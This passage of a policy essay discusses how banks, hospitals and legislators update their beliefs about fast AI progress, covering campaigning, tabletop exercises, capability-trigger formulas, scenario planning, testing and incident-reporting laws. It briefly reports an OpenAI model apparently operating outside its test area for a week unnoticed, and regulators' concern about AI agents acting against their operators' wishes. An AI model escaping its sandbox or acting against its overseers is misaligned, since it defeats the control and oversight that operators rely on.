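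The joint statement also gives little guidance about future AI, and no demonstration can fill that gap. It describes what AI could do in May and adds only that the risks should increase as better models appear. A security chief who had assumed that AI would not improve beyond March's models could accept the whole statement and then make the same assumption about Mythos. By December that would also have been wrong, because OpenAI's newest models were taking over a test network much harder than the one Mythos had beaten.

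### Briefing legislators

The campaign group ControlAI, which wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, briefs politicians individually. Baroness Berger, who asked ministers in February when superintelligence would arrive, leads its campaign in Parliament. lgonza (2026) and a co-author, whose organisation works with ControlAI, report that 125 British legislators signed its statement between December 2024 and 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings, and 48.5% of the legislators they met who had not previously supported the campaign signed afterwards.

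That is a high rate for a new campaign, but the legislators who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the invitation. Nobody knows how many would have signed after reading a letter. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because 48.5% of 160 is only 78. Some legislators signed without a meeting, and others may have attended in groups.

Signing the statement also doesn't show when, or whether, a legislator expects superintelligence. The statement says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems. A legislator could agree with both claims while expecting superintelligence in 2100 or never. ControlAI could learn more by asking legislators, before and after each meeting, when they expect AI to reach a defined ability.

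Besides gathering signatures, the campaign has won support for an amendment that ControlAI helped draft. Eleven MPs backed the amendment in March 2026. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May.

However, backbench legislators don't run any controls. Ministers hear mostly from companies, so their information about how fast AI is improving will usually come from businesses that sell AI. lgonza counts at least 530 documented meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

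### Exercises and hands-on use

In a tabletop exercise, managers talk through an invented emergency and decide what they would do. Many institutions run these exercises to prepare for cyberattacks, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether they change what participants expect of AI.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *The As-If Machine*. They built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives under a different policy, and tested it in two experiments, one on science funding with 1,007 participants and one on satellite cybersecurity with 894. Some participants wrote their own story with the system, some read a scenario written by an expert, and some used the system to write about something unrelated.

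Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than the expert's scenario did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. That is about enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 64th percentile. Compared with unrelated writing, the increases were 0.80 and 0.90. These figures suggest that the expert's scenario alone produced more than half of the effect, so a hospital without such a system could get much of the benefit from two well-written pages about a day without patient records.

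Feeling close to a risk is different from thinking it likely. A vivid story about an absurd danger might make people feel just as close to it, and an exercise designer who expects too much of AI could pass that error on to the participants. Exercises may be most useful for people who accept a forecast but don't act on it, since they need to see what it means for their own department more than they need a new probability.

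Another common recommendation is to use AI, but what people learn depends on what they use it for. Directors who summarise board papers with AI learn little about its ability to hack, and even experienced programmers have misjudged how much time AI saves them. Using AI for cyber defence is more relevant experience. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI*, a guide published under its information-sharing forum, explains how to build the software and safeguards a firm needs around a frontier model to use it this way. A security chief who watches a model find a real flaw in the firm's own system gets evidence about the ability that matters, but only for the current model.

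### Rules that don't require agreement

One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration argued that a 1% chance of a disaster that kills most of humanity calls for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. People who disagree about the odds can still agree on what to do, and institutions can use this by adopting rules that lead to action whatever their managers believe.

A capability trigger is a commitment to review a plan when AI reaches a stated level. Sceptics should find such a commitment easy to accept, since they expect AI never to reach that level. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments revise their forecasts of slower progress if, for example, AI systems automate more than half of AI research. They add that annual assessments will be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s.

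Suppose a hospital decides that its old records system will be unsafe once AI can complete 40-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and replacing the system takes 18 months. If the length of task AI can complete at that success rate doubles every six months, it will double three times during the replacement, so the hospital has to start when AI reaches 40 ÷ 2³ = 5 hours. In general, the trigger for starting should be H ÷ 2^(L/d), where H is the dangerous level, L the lead time and d the doubling time. The 40 hours is invented, but the formula doesn't depend on it.

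| Lead time | Trigger if d = 4 months | Trigger if d = 6 months | Trigger if d = 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14 hours | 20 hours | 24 hours |
| 18 months | 1 hour 46 minutes | 5 hours | 8 hours 25 minutes |
| 36 months | 5 minutes | 38 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes |

METR's record of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 had passed every trigger in the bottom row but only the first in the middle row. The hospital can't choose a trigger without assuming a doubling time, so a rule meant to make beliefs unnecessary can still depend on a wrong belief about the pace of progress. The rule does correct wrong beliefs about how capable AI is today, and a cautious hospital can choose the shorter doubling time, though it would then start early.

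Triggers can also fail for practical reasons. The NCSC's 2024 trigger, a breakthrough on the scale of AGI, was set too high to be useful. A trigger won't fire if nobody is assigned to watch it, and if it has no budget attached, it will lead to discussion but no action. AI can also jump past a trigger in a single release, as happened with the AI Security Institute's hardest test network.

Planning for a range of scenarios depends less on an accurate forecast. Sarma and colleagues compare AI to a conflict over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without agreeing how likely it is. The hypothetical bank with the voice check could consider three cases, in which cloned voices can get past the check in six months, two years or five years. Replacing the check takes 18 months. In the first case the bank needs a stopgap now, in the second it must start the replacement within six months, and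 in the third it can wait. Listing the services that depend on the check helps in all three cases, so the bank can do that before there is agreement on which is most likely.

The people writing the scenarios may share the belief that needs correcting. If the Bank of England bases its 2027 test on what Mythos could do, firms will practise against an attacker more than a year out of date. Officials could avoid this by including at least one scenario with an AI more capable than any they have seen.

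Independent testing can show that a vendor exaggerated or that a sceptic's view is out of date. Sarma and colleagues want governments to fund testing outside the AI companies, with secret or frequently changed questions, because models often reach top scores on leading benchmarks within two years. A bank can test on a smaller scale by trying the newest voice-cloning tools on its own voice check every month.

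A model's failure on a capability test is weak evidence that it is safe. If the model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, there is about a 60% chance that ten attempts will all fail (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60) and about an 8% chance that 50 will. A criminal can make far more than 50 attempts. Testers also see only the models that companies give them, and the strongest may still be unreleased.

Incident reports can provide the evidence of harm that some institutions wait for. *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, reports that California's SB 53 has required developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026. From 1 January 2027, New York will require these reports within 72 hours from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A risk manager who has to list past incidents on a form would then have some to cite, where today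 there may be only rumours.

A developer can report an incident only after noticing it. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that OpenAI's model had reportedly been outside its test area for a week before the company realised. A 72-hour reporting deadline would not have helped during that week. The reports go to state authorities, so a British hospital will benefit only if those authorities publish what they learn. The laws also don't cover criminals, who have no reason to report their successes, and an incident that injures nobody may fall outside the legal definition.

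### Do corrections last, and do they spread?

The concern that Mythos raised at the Bank of England has lasted at least seven months. In the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee wrote that AI agents and freely available models had become more capable, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control agents. The authorities were concerned in May about people using AI to attack, and by November the committee was also concerned about AI acting against its operators' wishes.

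That doesn't show how long the effect of one demonstration alone would last, because new incidents and stronger models kept arriving. Some of those events got little attention. Baroness Berger told Ahmed that she had to scroll a long way through her news to find OpenAI's incident. Ahmed reported that "more than 125" legislators backed ControlAI's campaign in late July, close to the figure for early May, although rounding may hide some growth.

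There is less evidence that when risk owners correct their beliefs about one risk, they also correct their beliefs about others. As announced, the Bank's 2027 test covers cyberattacks and disruption, but not the committee's 2025 concern that trading systems might learn to profit from market stress. Corrections also failed to spread inside the AI companies, where engineers planned to replace their cryptography over several years while the companies' own models were learning to find weaknesses in it. After ChatGPT's launch, American local officials wanted more regulation but hardly changed their forecasts for jobs or health by 2050.

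At the invented bank, Mythos would probably lead the security chief to raise the score for hacking. The head of telephone banking, who owns the entry for voice cloning, would have no reason to reopen it before the annual review, although both entries depend on how fast AI is improving. The bank could require a review of every entry that depends on AI whenever a trigger fires for one of them. It would need a column in the register for the assumptions about AI behind each entry, and staff would have to fill it in before the next model is released.
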